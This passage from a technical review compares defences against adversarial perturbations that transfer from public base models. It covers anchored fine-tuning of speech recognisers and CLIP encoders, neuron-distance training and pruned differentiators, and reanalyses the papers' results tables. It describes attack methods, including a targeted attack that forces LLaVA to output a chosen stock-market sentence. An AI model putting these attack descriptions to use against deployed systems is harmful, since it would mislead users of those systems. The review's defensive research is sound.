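The self-anchor gives 35% to 47% of the frozen anchor's improvement under attack. So discouraging displacement accounts for less than half of the benefit, and the rest comes from the pull towards the base model's clean representation. That pull is unrelated to how sensitive the encoder is to its input, which makes the penalty's name even less apt.

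The frozen anchor usually gives a larger penalty than the self-anchor at the same weight, as in the worked example, so its advantage might come only from the stronger penalty. This is less likely given that doubling the frozen anchor's weight from 2.5 to 5 barely improved robustness, but the researchers did not try the self-anchor at other weights.

They argue that the frozen anchor suits the threat better because it keeps a connection to the public model that the attacker uses. A more concrete explanation may be that the frozen anchor is a better training target. Adversarial training disturbs the fine-tuned model's own clean representation, so the self-anchor trains the model to reproduce the disturbed version. The base model's representation comes from extensive pretraining and does not change during fine-tuning. Whisper's lower clean WER with the frozen anchor fits this explanation, but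 wav2vec2's higher clean WER does not.

### Lower sensitivity and fewer errors

The paper also reports the average of ‖J(x)δ‖², the first-order estimate of squared displacement, for models trained with and without the penalty. The table lists these averages next to WER under attack.

| Language | Model | Sensitivity, no penalty | Sensitivity, penalty | Attacked WER, no penalty | Attacked WER, penalty |
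|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Polish | Whisper-medium | 438,244 | 147,456 | 28.4 | 24.2 |
| Polish | wav2vec2-large | 5,041 | 529 | 26.5 | 24.8 |
| Polish | MMS-1B | 30,976 | 17,424 | 19.2 | 17.2 |
| Portuguese | Whisper-medium | 338,724 | 96,721 | 26.0 | 21.7 |
| Portuguese | wav2vec2-large | 3,600 | 625 | 34.5 | 32.7 |
| Portuguese | MMS-1B | 28,224 | 12,769 | 25.2 | 23.1 |

Sensitivity fell in all six settings, so the penalty reduces displacement even though it measures distance from a different point. But the size of the reduction poorly predicts how many errors it prevents. For wav2vec2 in Polish, sensitivity fell more than ninefold and WER under attack fell by 1.7 points. For Whisper, sensitivity fell threefold and WER under attack fell by 4.2 points.

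All twelve sensitivity figures are perfect squares. For example, 438,244 is 662² and 529 is 23². Near 438,244, only about one whole number in 1,300 is a perfect square, so this is almost certainly not a coincidence. The researchers most likely averaged the length of J(x)δ over the recordings, rounded the average to a whole number and squared it.

If so, the table contains the square of the average length instead of the average squared length. The average squared length equals the square of the average plus the variance of the length across recordings, so the exact ratios would be unreliable as measures of average squared sensitivity. The average length would still have fallen in every setting.

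Taking square roots reduces the mismatch with WER but doesn't remove it. For wav2vec2 in Polish, the average length would have fallen from 71 to 23. If the errors added by the attack were proportional to this length, they would have dropped from 10.1 per 100 words to about 3.3, but they dropped only to 8.0.

Some of the displacement that the penalty removed was probably harmless, because it lay in directions that already had no effect on the rest of the recogniser. The layers after the encoder may also have become more sensitive to the displacement that remained, as Jakubovitz and Giryes suspected in their image classifiers. Measuring the change in the final output probabilities would help distinguish these explanations.

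The sensitivity figures also can't be used to tell which recogniser is most robust, because they are sums over all activations and so depend on the size of the representation and the scale of its values. Cosine similarity ignores overall scale, but it can also be misleading. *Speech Tokenizers are Vulnerable* (Zhang, Mi and colleagues, 2026) attacked Whisper and HuBERT, another speech encoder, and compared the final-layer representations of clean and attacked speech. The cosine similarity was 0.854 for Whisper and 0.079 for HuBERT, although WER exceeded 100% for both.

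### When the new task needs different representations

Using the frozen base model as an anchor makes sense only if its representation of clean input is worth keeping. This is fairly safe to assume in TransferBreaker's experiments, because the base recognisers could already transcribe all three languages. But ordinary fine-tuning made them considerably more accurate, and some of that improvement may require the encoder to change. The penalty discourages changes to the encoder whether they help transcription or make the model more vulnerable.

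Wav2vec2 loses a little clean accuracy and Whisper doesn't, which may be because more of Whisper's network comes after the point where the penalty applies. Whisper's large decoder can adapt to the new language while the encoder stays close to its anchor. In wav2vec2, nearly the whole network comes before that point. This is at most part of the explanation, because MMS-1B has a similar design to wav2vec2 and loses almost nothing.

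A less restrictive design would put a small trainable network between the encoder and the anchor. Li and colleagues did this in their video method, so the new encoder only had to produce features from which the extra network could predict the frozen encoder's output. The new encoders outperformed the frozen ones used to train them. TransferBreaker compares the two representations directly, which leaves its encoder less room to improve on the base model's.

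Results from image retrieval show how much an anchor can reduce robustness. In *Anchored Rank-Adversarial Fine-Tuning of Pretrained Visual Place Recognition Models*, Kira, Rasheed and Mazzara (2026) fine-tuned models that identify where a photo was taken by finding the most similar photo in a database of known places. Their penalty has the same form as TransferBreaker's, without the division by d. However, they computed the training perturbations on the model being trained and tested it with white-box attacks. The table shows how often the top match was correct for one of their models on two collections of photos.

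| Anchor | MSLS, clean (%) | MSLS, attacked at ε = 4 (%) | Nordland, clean (%) | Nordland, attacked at ε = 4 (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 50.0 | 19.8 | 58.0 | 8.0 |
| Frozen base model | 60.4 | 10.3 | 70.4 | 2.4 |

The anchor preserved 10 to 12 points of clean accuracy but removed about half of the robust accuracy on MSLS and more than two thirds on Nordland. In speech, anchoring mainly improved robustness and had little effect on clean accuracy. The difference may come from the attacks. Resisting a white-box attack probably requires larger changes to the model than resisting perturbations crafted on its base, and an anchor limits those changes. Nafez and colleagues did not compare models with and without the penalty under white-box attacks, so this explanation remains untested in speech.

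An anchor also preserves the base model's behaviour only on inputs like the training data. With the anchor, Kira and colleagues' final models lost less than 5 points of clean accuracy on validation photos, but 17 to 24 points on two test collections with very different seasons and lighting. Some of the loss on Nordland, one of these collections, came from fine-tuning itself, which lowered accuracy by 6.5 points even without attacks.

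They suggest applying the anchor to unlabelled photos from the places where the model will operate. A company with many untranscribed recordings could similarly apply TransferBreaker's penalty to them, using the base model's own transcripts to compute the perturbations.

The anchor can come from a model other than the base. Zhang, Mi and colleagues trained a *speech tokenizer*, which converts audio into units that a language model can process, to match a frozen Whisper encoder's representation of clean speech. They first trained it on speech with random noise, then fine-tuned it on 2,000 recordings perturbed by their own attack. The second stage raised a language model's score on spoken commands under attack from 62.4 to 77.9. Its score on clean speech fell only slightly, from 93.0 to 92.7, but its score on speech with random noise fell from 92.9 to 89.3.

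Both stages used the Whisper anchor, so the improvement from 62.4 to 77.9 doesn't show how much the anchor contributed. But the choice of anchor did matter. With HuBERT in place of Whisper in the first stage, the tokenizer reconstructed audio equally well, but its score on a simpler version of the spoken-command test fell from 73.9 to 31.5.

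## Image-text models anchored to their original embeddings

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, has an image encoder and a text encoder. They were trained together on 400 million captioned images to give an image and the text describing it similar latent representations, or *embeddings*. To classify an image, CLIP compares its embedding with those of descriptions such as "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat" and picks the most similar one, so it can handle new classes without further training.

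Adversarial fine-tuning on one dataset damages this zero-shot ability. *Robust CLIP* (Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues, 2024) adversarially fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet labels with a budget of ε = 2. Clean accuracy on ImageNet rose from 74.9% to 80.2%, but average clean accuracy on 13 other datasets fell from 73.1% to 60.0%.

Their own method, FARE, keeps the new embeddings close to the original model's. It retained 67.0% clean accuracy on the same 13 datasets, with almost the same robustness at ε = 2. When they put the FARE encoder into an image-captioning model, perturbations crafted with the original CLIP no longer had a noticeable effect.

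### The TeCoA, PMG-AFT and FARE losses

Let h_t(x) and h_b(x) be the embeddings of image x from the fine-tuned encoder and the original one, and let u_k be the text embedding for class k. CLIP turns similarities into probabilities with

$$p_t(k\mid x) = \frac{\exp\big(\cos(h_t(x),u_k)/\tau\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big(\cos(h_t(x),u_j)/\tau\big)}$$

where the temperature τ is a constant from pretraining. Write p_b for the same probabilities computed with h_b. For an image with correct class y, the three losses are

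$$L_{\text{TeCoA}} = -\log p_t(y\mid x+\delta)$$

$$L_{\text{PMG}} = L_{\text{TeCoA}} + \mathrm{KL}\big(p_t(x+\delta)\,\Vert\,p_b(x+\delta)\big) + \mathrm{KL}\big(p_t(x+\delta)\,\Vert\,p_t(x)\big)$$

$$L_{\text{FARE}} = \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon}\lVert h_t(x+\delta)-h_b(x)\rVert_2^2$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions match and grows as they become more different. In TeCoA and PMG-AFT, δ is the perturbation that maximises the TeCoA loss. All three methods run PGD on the model being trained and leave the text encoder frozen.

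*Understanding Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness for Large-Scale Models* (Mao, Geng and colleagues, 2022) introduced TeCoA, which is standard adversarial fine-tuning with CLIP's text embeddings in place of a new classifier. *Navigating the Trade-off* (2025), a review of these defences, explains that ordinary adversarial training breaks the link between images and text that zero-shot classification depends on. With the text embeddings in the loss, robust accuracy rose by an average of more than 31 points across ImageNet and 15 other datasets.

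Schlarmann and colleagues point out two remaining weaknesses in TeCoA. It only protects the relation between images and the ImageNet class names, so embeddings can shift badly relative to other text. It also uses cosine similarity, which ignores the length of an embedding, and other models that use CLIP's image encoder may depend on that length.

*Pre-trained Model Guided Fine-Tuning for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduces PMG-AFT, which adds guidance from the frozen CLIP's predictions. Unlike FARE, it uses the frozen model's output for the *perturbed* image. Early in training, a perturbation that fools the new model will usually fool the original too, so this guidance may train the new model to repeat some of the original's mistakes.

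The results fit that concern. Adding the frozen-model term to TeCoA raised average clean accuracy from 47.0% to 58.3%, but it raised robust accuracy only from 27.0% to 28.4%. Adding the last term, which compares the new model's perturbed and clean predictions, then raised robust accuracy to 32.0% and lowered clean accuracy to 55.7%.

### FARE as a latent penalty

FARE's loss has the same form as TransferBreaker's Latent Jacobian Regularization, apart from a constant factor, with the original CLIP's clean embedding as the frozen anchor. However, Base-AFT computes perturbations on the frozen base model, while FARE searches for the perturbation that currently moves the new model's embedding furthest from the anchor.

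FARE also has no other loss term, so it needs no labels. It therefore shows that an anchor alone can protect an image encoder, at least when the perturbations come from the model being trained. The speech experiments left open whether an anchor alone could protect a model.

The maximum in FARE's loss gives it a useful property. Since δ = 0 is one of the allowed perturbations, the loss is never smaller than the squared clean drift. The triangle inequality then limits the adversarial displacement as well:

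$$\lVert h_t(x)-h_b(x)\rVert_2 \le \sqrt{L_{\text{FARE}}}, \qquad \lVert h_t(x+\delta)-h_t(x)\rVert_2 \le 2\sqrt{L_{\text{FARE}}}$$

Drift and displacement therefore can't cancel out, whereas they can when a penalty uses a single fixed perturbation. PGD only approximates the maximum, so training does not strictly guarantee either limit.

Schlarmann and colleagues also proved that a small change in the embedding preserves its similarity to every possible text embedding u:

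$$\big|\cos(h_t(x),u)-\cos(h_b(x),u)\big| \;\le\; \frac{2\,\lVert h_t(x)-h_b(x)\rVert_2}{\max\big(\lVert h_t(x)\rVert_2,\lVert h_b(x)\rVert_2\big)}$$

The proof works for any two embeddings, so h_t(x + δ) can replace h_t(x). If the original embedding has length 10 and h_t(x + δ) is 0.5 away from it, no cosine similarity can change by more than 0.1. The predicted class then stays the same if its similarity originally exceeded every other class's by more than 0.2. The bound covers classes that never appeared in training, which TeCoA's loss doesn't address.

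They then measured the squared distance from the original CLIP's clean embedding on 500 ImageNet images. For encoders trained at ε = 2, it averaged 237 with TeCoA and 33 with FARE before any attack. Under an attack at ε = 4, it rose to 302 and 104, compared with 904 for the original CLIP. Fine-tuning with TeCoA had therefore moved the embeddings of clean images a long way, which helps explain its poor accuracy on other datasets.

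### White-box results on ImageNet and other datasets

The main comparison uses ViT-L/14, a large version of CLIP, fine-tuned on ImageNet for two epochs with each method. The attacks are two of the four in AutoAttack, run on the fine-tuned model itself. "Others" is the average over the 13 zero-shot datasets, and all figures are percentages.

| Method | Training ε | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, ε = 2 | ImageNet, ε = 4 | Others, clean | Others, ε = 2 | Others, ε = 4 |
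|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Original CLIP | – | 74.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 73.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| TeCoA | 2 | 80.2 | 62.3 | 37.3 | 60.0 | 43.6 | 27.0 |
| FARE | 2 | 74.2 | 46.1 | 16.6 | 67.0 | 43.1 | 20.5 |
| TeCoA | 4 | 75.2 | 60.6 | 44.3 | 54.2 | 42.3 | 31.9 |
| FARE | 4 | 70.4 | 52.4 | 33.3 | 61.1 | 45.9 | 32.4 |

TeCoA does better on ImageNet because it trains on the labels. An organisation that only needs to classify one labelled dataset has little reason to choose FARE. On the other datasets, FARE's advantage is mostly in clean accuracy, which is about 7 points higher at both training budgets.

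FARE's half-point lead in the bottom right of the table comes almost entirely from PCAM, a two-class dataset of tissue images. The FARE encoder scores 50.0% on PCAM without an attack and 50.2% at ε = 4, about what a classifier would get by giving every image the same label. TeCoA falls to 44.0%. Without PCAM, both methods average about 31% at ε = 4.

Clean accuracy also falls much further on some datasets than on average. On EuroSAT, a satellite photo dataset, it drops from 62.6% to 25.4% with FARE at ε = 2 and to 18.3% at ε = 4. Training a model to stay close to the original embeddings on ImageNet photos evidently doesn't keep it close on every kind of image.

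Wang and colleagues tested PMG-AFT with a smaller version of CLIP, ViT-B/32, fine-tuned at ε = 1 on TinyImageNet, a 200-class collection of small photos. Average accuracy under AutoAttack across TinyImageNet and 15 other datasets was 1.7% for the original CLIP, 10.3% for TeCoA and 17.9% for PMG-AFT. Average clean accuracy was 60.0%, 47.0% and 55.7%, respectively. On TinyImageNet itself, PMG-AFT was slightly less accurate than TeCoA both with and without an attack.

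Those clean averages probably contain a copying error. For each fine-tuned model, the paper lists the same clean accuracy for PCAM as for Stanford Cars, and that figure is lower than the model's PCAM accuracy under PGD. Correcting the error would raise TeCoA's average by about a point and PMG-AFT's by somewhat less, so PMG-AFT would still be well ahead.

### How the training budget changes the trade-off

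In *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models*, Cui, Guan and Zhang (2026) compared the three methods at four budgets. They fine-tuned ViT-B/32 on ImageNet and averaged the results over ImageNet and 15 other datasets, on which the original model averages 65.6% clean accuracy. They measured each model's robust accuracy against attacks with the same budget used to train it.

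| Budget | TeCoA, clean (%) | TeCoA, robust (%) | PMG-AFT, clean (%) | PMG-AFT, robust (%) | FARE, clean (%) | FARE, robust (%) |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 56.3 | 38.4 | 59.6 | 42.7 | 61.9 | 38.7 |
| 2 | 49.2 | 26.3 | 54.1 | 32.0 | 57.1 | 29.3 |
| 3 | 42.9 | 18.9 | 46.3 | 22.6 | 52.5 | 22.8 |
| 4 | 37.5 | 14.0 | 42.0 | 17.6 | 47.7 | 17.9 |

FARE loses between 4 and 5 points of clean accuracy with each extra level, and the other two methods usually lose more. PMG-AFT is more robust than FARE at the two smaller budgets, but at the larger ones it has no advantage to offset its lower clean accuracy.

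In Schlarmann and colleagues' results for ViT-L/14, raising FARE's training budget from ε = 2 to ε = 4 lowers zero-shot clean accuracy by 5.9 points. Robust accuracy rises by 11.9 points under attack at ε = 4, but by only 2.8 points at ε = 2. Training for the larger budget therefore makes most sense if the organisation expects perturbations that large.

FARE's protection also weakens quickly when attacks exceed the perturbation size used in training. With ViT-B/32 trained at ε = 1, FARE and TeCoA both had about 38% zero-shot robust accuracy against attacks at ε = 1. At ε = 2, FARE fell to 20.1% and TeCoA to 26.6%. FARE had higher clean accuracy, at 60.5% compared with 53.1% for TeCoA.

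Some of the early differences between methods came from training settings. Mao and colleagues trained TeCoA with two PGD steps for ten epochs. Schlarmann and colleagues retrained it with ten steps for two epochs, which raised its clean accuracy on ImageNet from 54.6% to 70.3% and its robust accuracy at ε = 1 from 35.8% to 53.2%. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) uses the newer settings for TeCoA, which makes the comparison fairer.

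### Vision-language models that use the encoder

Many models that describe images or answer questions about them consist of a CLIP image encoder connected to a language model. Schlarmann and colleagues replaced the encoder in two of these, LLaVA-1.5 and OpenFlamingo, without retraining anything else. The table gives LLaVA's results under white-box attack, with CIDEr scores for captions and percent accuracy for answers. CIDEr measures similarity to human-written captions and can exceed 100.

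| Encoder | Training ε | Captions, clean | Captions, ε = 2 | Captions, ε = 4 | Answers, clean | Answers, ε = 2 | Answers, ε = 4 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Original CLIP | – | 115.5 | 4.0 | 3.1 | 74.5 | 2.9 | 0.0 |
| TeCoA | 2 | 98.4 | 44.2 | 30.3 | 66.9 | 33.8 | 21.8 |
| FARE | 2 | 109.9 | 53.6 | 31.0 | 71.7 | 34.9 | 23.0 |
| TeCoA | 4 | 88.3 | 50.9 | 35.3 | 63.2 | 41.0 | 31.7 |
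| FARE | 4 | 102.4 | 57.1 | 40.9 | 68.3 | 40.7 | 30.5 |

FARE preserves the quality of captions for clean images much better than TeCoA, as one would expect if the language model relies on the original embeddings. It is also at least as robust as TeCoA on captioning. On question answering, TeCoA is slightly more robust when both are trained at ε = 4.

They also tried to make LLaVA output an exact chosen sentence, such as "Sell your stocks. Financial markets are crashing". At ε = 4, this worked in all 150 attempts with the original encoder, in 2.0% with FARE trained at ε = 2, and in none with FARE or TeCoA trained at ε = 4. As with the purifiers for speech, preventing a particular output is easier than preserving the right one. The FARE model trained at ε = 4 still lost 60% of its caption score under the untargeted white-box attack.

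### Attacks crafted on the original CLIP

Schlarmann and colleagues also ran a transfer test, which is closest to the case of an attacker who has only the base model. They perturbed caption images at ε = 4 against LLaVA and OpenFlamingo with the original CLIP, then gave those images to the versions with robust encoders. These are the resulting caption scores.

| Encoder in the target | LLaVA, images crafted on LLaVA | LLaVA, images crafted on OpenFlamingo | OpenFlamingo, images crafted on OpenFlamingo | OpenFlamingo, images crafted on LLaVA |
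|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Original CLIP | 3.1 | 25.5 | 1.1 | 8.3 |
| TeCoA, ε = 2 | 105.7 | 102.5 | 79.0 | 74.7 |
| FARE, ε = 2 | 115.5 | 115.9 | 85.5 | 78.0 |
| TeCoA, ε = 4 | 95.7 | 93.5 | 69.9 | 65.0 |
| FARE, ε = 4 | 105.3 | 108.8 | 79.9 | 75.7 |

The first row shows the danger of sharing a public encoder. LLaVA and OpenFlamingo have different language models, but adversarial images crafted on one still ruin the captions the other writes.

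The attack has almost no effect on any of the robust encoders. Some scores are higher than the clean ones, probably because the attacked scores cover only 500 images and the clean scores cover the whole test set. Since all the robust encoders withstand the attack, the best choice is the one with the best clean captions, FARE trained at ε = 2. Training at ε = 4 lowers caption quality and brings no visible benefit against this attacker. An even smaller budget might be enough, but Schlarmann and colleagues didn't include one in the transfer test.

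TeCoA also stops these perturbations, so the defence here doesn't depend on the anchor. The anchor reduces the loss of clean performance. In the speech experiments, by contrast, standard adversarial fine-tuning left many more errors under transferred attacks than Base-AFT did.

Attackers might produce stronger attacks by crafting perturbations on a defended model instead of the base model. Fenaux and colleagues found that defended image classifiers are more vulnerable to perturbations from other defended models, and Schlarmann and colleagues have published their robust encoders. If an organisation deploys one of those encoders unchanged, attackers have white-box access to it. Training a private robust encoder takes only about 0.2% of the computation used to train CLIP, but attackers could still craft perturbations on the published ones.

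The transfer test also covers only captions. The main robustness tests of PMG-AFT and the two 2026 methods described below use white-box attacks, so they don't show how well those methods resist perturbations crafted on the original CLIP.

### Successors from 2025 and 2026

Khodabandeh and colleagues found that FARE becomes unstable at large budgets. At ε = 8 and ε = 10, clean accuracy drops sharply early in training, a problem similar to the one that budget scheduling addresses in ordinary encoders. Their method, LORE, minimises FARE's loss subject to a limit on clean drift:

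$$\lVert h_t(x)-h_b(x)\rVert_2^2 \;\le\; \rho\,\lVert h_b(x)\rVert_2^2$$

A small extra network sets the weight of this constraint for each image and raises it when the drift exceeds the limit. The limit guarantees that no image-text cosine similarity changes by more than 2√ρ on clean images, which is about 0.63 at ρ = 0.1, one of the settings used. This guarantee is very loose, so the main evidence for LORE is that it was more robust in experiments than a fixed drift penalty at comparable clean accuracy.

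Xing, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Finetune Like You Pretrain*, changed the training data instead. Their method, AdvFLYP, fine-tunes CLIP on a million captioned images from the web. It uses the same kind of loss as pretraining, which trains the model to match each perturbed image to its caption among the others in the batch. They also tested penalties on changes in the model's predictions and embeddings. Each penalty compares the fine-tuned model's output for a perturbed image with the original model's output for the same image and with the fine-tuned model's output for the clean image.

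| AdvFLYP version | Clean accuracy (%) | AutoAttack accuracy at ε = 1 (%) |
|---|---:|---:|
| No penalty | 54.3 | 34.9 |
| Prediction penalty | 53.9 | 37.4 |
| Embedding penalty | 57.5 | 35.0 |
| Both penalties | 55.8 | 37.7 |

On average across 14 datasets, the embedding penalty improves clean accuracy and the prediction penalty improves robustness. In the same tests, TeCoA had 51.4% clean and 32.2% robust accuracy, while FARE had 59.5% and 21.0%.

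FARE's low robustness there is suspicious, because Schlarmann and colleagues measured 38.0% with the same model size and budget on a similar set of datasets. Xing and colleagues trained with two PGD steps, whereas FARE normally uses ten. In a later comparison by Cui and colleagues, with training on captioned images and ε = 2, FARE beat AdvFLYP on both clean accuracy (59.4% against 57.0%) and robust accuracy (30.1% against 29.0%). AdvFLYP still beat TeCoA in that comparison.

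Results for TGA-ZSR, a method that preserves which parts of an image CLIP attends to, are another reason for caution about these comparisons. Xing and colleagues measured 37.9% accuracy under PGD but only 0.07% under AutoAttack, which suggests gradient masking. Cui and colleagues measured 29.3% at the larger budget of ε = 2, but they trained their own version and used only two of AutoAttack's four attacks. Either difference could explain why their result is so much higher than Xing and colleagues' AutoAttack result.

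Cui and colleagues' own method, TRAG, has the best overall results in their comparison. It starts from the change in the normalised embedding,

$$\Delta r = \frac{h_t(x+\delta)}{\lVert h_t(x+\delta)\rVert_2}-\frac{h_b(x)}{\lVert h_b(x)\rVert_2}$$

Matching embeddings, as FARE does, penalises this change equally in every direction. Matching predictions to the original model's clean ones mainly penalises changes that affect the training classes. For small changes and unit-length text embeddings, that penalty is approximately

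$$\frac{1}{4\tau^2}\sum_{i,j} p_b(i\mid x)\,p_b(j\mid x)\,\big((u_i-u_j)\cdot\Delta r\big)^2$$

If every class is a breed of dog, a change that would make the model confuse cars with lorries may cost almost nothing. TRAG tries to cover meanings beyond the training classes without penalising every direction equally. It builds its penalty in four steps:

1. Compute how the frozen text encoder's output changes when the word embeddings in a class name change slightly. This gives a Jacobian for each of the 1,000 ImageNet class names.
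2. Turn each Jacobian into a matrix that gives more weight to the directions in which the text embedding moves most.
3. Average these matrices for each image, giving more weight to class names that the original CLIP considers a good match.
4. Rescale the average M_x to a fixed total weight, and add 15 times the penalty Δrᵀ M_x Δr to the TeCoA loss.

Cui and colleagues also combined TeCoA with plain embedding or prediction matching, which helps show where the improvement comes from. Their earlier method, AGFT, replaces the correct labels in TeCoA with softened predictions from the original CLIP. The table gives averages over ImageNet and the 15 other datasets at ε = 2.

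| Method | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---:|---:|
| TeCoA | 49.2 | 26.3 |
| FARE | 57.1 | 29.3 |
| AGFT | 56.4 | 33.6 |
| TeCoA with prediction matching | 54.8 | 34.9 |
| TeCoA with embedding matching | 58.7 | 34.4 |
| TRAG | 59.6 | 35.1 |

Most of TRAG's improvement over FARE comes from combining a classification loss with a frozen anchor. Plain embedding matching already provides such an anchor, and adding directions from the text encoder improves each measure by less than a point. TransferBreaker has the same basic design but uses a transcription loss instead of TeCoA's classification loss.

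TRAG's lead over FARE in clean accuracy also comes partly from ImageNet, where TRAG trains on the labels and FARE doesn't. Without ImageNet, the lead on the 15 zero-shot datasets shrinks from 2.5 points to 1.7. At ε = 4, TRAG has 54.6% clean and 22.2% robust accuracy, compared with 49.0% and 21.4% for AGFT, so TRAG's advantage at larger budgets is mostly in clean accuracy.

TRAG's embeddings move further from the original model's than FARE's do. Under attack on the zero-shot datasets, the average squared distance between normalised embeddings is 0.271 for TRAG and 0.194 for FARE. TRAG still keeps more of the original model's correct predictions, 46.3% compared with 39.7% for FARE. An anchored model can therefore change considerably without losing accuracy, as long as the changes are in directions that have little effect on comparisons between images and text.

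## Training the new model to differ from its base

The anchored defences keep a fine-tuned model close to its base on clean inputs. Other researchers have tried the opposite, reasoning that if attacks carry over because the two models are alike, training should make the private fine-tuned model less like its public base.

The results depend on which similarities to the base model the training removes. A 2018 defence pushed the two models' internal activations apart, which made it much harder for attackers to choose which wrong answer they got, but they could still cause a wrong answer more than 90% of the time. Renofeation, a 2020 method that starts from random weights, worked far better. Attacks on it succeeded 7% of the time on average, compared with 56% for ordinary fine-tuning. Later work suggests that attackers can overcome this kind of defence by training similar models of their own.

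### Attacks that copy an internal representation

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2018), in *With Great Training Comes Great Vulnerability*, studied image classifiers built by copying a public network, freezing its first K layers and training the rest. Their attack starts with a source image x_s and a target image x_t, which belongs to the class the attacker wants. It then solves

$$\min_{x'}\; \lVert T_K(x') - T_K(x_t)\rVert_2 \qquad \text{subject to} \qquad d(x', x_s) < P$$

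T_K is the public network's latent representation at layer K, d measures how different two images look to a person, and P is the perturbation budget. If two images have exactly the same representation at layer K, every later layer receives the same input for both, so the private classifier must give them the same label whatever its later weights are.

This is a *targeted* attack. For an *untargeted* attack, which succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong label, they tried five target images and kept the attempt with the closest match.

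The attack worked best against classifiers in which only the final layer was new. On a face recogniser for 65 people, targeted attacks succeeded 92.6% of the time and untargeted ones always did. On a flower classifier with every layer fine-tuned, targeted attacks succeeded 1.1% of the time and untargeted ones 37.25%.

Wang and colleagues concluded that full fine-tuning generally resists the attack, so they designed their defence for models with frozen layers. That conclusion no longer holds, because later attacks, including one by Zheng and colleagues on vision transformers, succeed against fully fine-tuned models. Even in 2018, one fully fine-tuned model, a classifier of ants and bees built by following a PyTorch tutorial, gave the attacker's chosen label 87.4% of the time. Wang and colleagues think its weights had barely changed because it was trained briefly at a low learning rate.

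### Neuron-distance training

Their defence starts from the finished classifier, unfreezes every layer and retrains it on the same data with a constraint:

$$\min_\theta \sum_{x} L(f_\theta(x), y) \qquad \text{subject to} \qquad \sum_{x}\big\lVert\, |W_s| \circ \big(T_K(x)-S_K(x)\big)\big\rVert_2 > D_{\text{th}}$$

L is the classification loss, S_K is the private model's representation at layer K, and ∘ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. For each activation, |W_s| contains the total size of the weights leading out of it, so differences in influential activations count for more. Training enforces the constraint by adding a penalty whenever the total distance is below the threshold D_th. The organisation can raise D_th as long as clean accuracy stays acceptable.

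| Task | Model | Clean accuracy (%) | Targeted attack success (%) | Untargeted attack success (%) |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Faces | Undefended | 98.55 | 92.6 | 100 |
| Faces | Neuron distances | 95.69 | 30.87 | 91.45 |
| Irises | Undefended | 88.27 | 100 | 100 |
| Irises | Neuron distances | 91.0 | 12.6 | 94.83 |

The paper's earlier attack experiment gives 95.9% for targeted attacks on the undefended iris model instead of 100%, but the drop is large either way. The researchers say clean accuracy on irises is higher because retraining happened to find better weights. They don't separate the effect of the distance constraint from that of unfreezing the layers, which alone would end the exact match that the attack exploits.

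A large distance from the base model's representations also doesn't guarantee robustness. A network could double every activation at layer K and halve the weights that follow, which would change its representations greatly but leave its classification of every image the same, including adversarial ones. Training evidently didn't stop at this solution, because targeted attacks became much less successful.

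### Why targeted attacks suffer more

Suppose the attacker has matched the two representations perfectly on the base model, so that T_K(x′) = T_K(x_t). Write the retrained model's representation as S_K(x) = T_K(x) + r(x), where r is the change made by the defence. Then

$$S_K(x') - S_K(x_t) = r(x') - r(x_t)$$

The attacker doesn't know r, so they can't make the right-hand side zero. The adversarial image misses its target by an unpredictable amount, and the attack fails unless the image is still classified as the intended one of 65 faces or 1,000 irises.

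An untargeted attack only has to move the image away from its correct class. Its displacement from the source image is

$$S_K(x') - S_K(x_s) = \big(T_K(x_t) - T_K(x_s)\big) + \big(r(x') - r(x_s)\big)$$

The first bracket is the large shift the attacker created on the base model. The second bracket would have to cancel most of that shift to protect the image. The constraint makes r large but does not train it to cancel the shift, so the new model usually still misclassifies the image.

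Success rates for targeted attacks can therefore make a defence look safer than it is. Lei and colleagues, who designed a targeted attack on public encoders, count an attack as a failure if it changes the prediction to any label other than the one the attacker wanted. Neuron distances might help protect a door lock from someone impersonating a particular employee, but they would do little against a person trying to avoid recognition, or against the attacker in the speech experiments, who needs only a wrong transcript.

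The iris model is also very sensitive to noise, a problem that doesn't come from its base. Randomly removing 2% of the pixels lowered its clean accuracy from 88.27% to 51.93%. Moving its representations away from the base model's would not necessarily make it less sensitive.

The defence also made training take about ten times as long. For faces, training took two hours instead of several minutes, though organisations would spend this extra time only once per model.

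### Pruned two-class classifiers

In *Towards Defeating Misclassification Attacks Against Transfer Learning*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2019) instead add small checks around an ordinary fine-tuned classifier. Each check is a *distilled differentiator*, a copy of the base model that distinguishes only two classes. To make one, they delete the weights least active for those two classes, then retrain the copy. The deleted weights depend on the pair of classes, so the copies differ from the base model and from one another.

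At test time, the ordinary classifier predicts a class, say class A. The system then randomly picks five differentiators that compare A with some other class. It accepts the image if all five classify it as A and rejects it otherwise.

Wu and colleagues compared this with their own version of neuron-distance training, using 83 faces and 43 traffic signs.

| Task | Defence | Clean accuracy (%) | Targeted attack success (%) | Untargeted attack success (%) |
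|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Faces | None | 98.1 | 92.5 | 99.8 |
| Faces | Neuron distances | 95.1 | 20.6 | 79.0 |
| Faces | Differentiators | 91.6 | 6.1 | 8.5 |
| Traffic signs | None | 96.5 | 43.5 | 95.2 |
| Traffic signs | Neuron distances | 94.0 | 8.4 | 62.7 |
| Traffic signs | Differentiators | 92.9 | 5.6 | 8.1 |

The differentiators stop most untargeted attacks, while neuron distances don't. However, the differentiators' task is easier because they only have to detect that something is wrong, not recover the right label. They also reject some clean images, which lowers accuracy on faces by 6.5 points. Classifying an image on one processor core took 2.11 seconds with the checks and 0.54 seconds without them.

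The paper puts the extra memory at 3%, which is probably far too low for the whole system. Most of that 3% is about 14 MB of markers recording which weights to delete, with one bit for each weight in the network's large fully connected layers. This is enough for only one differentiator. Covering every pair of 83 faces takes 3,403 differentiators, whose markers would need about 48 GB if stored separately.

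### Starting again from random weights

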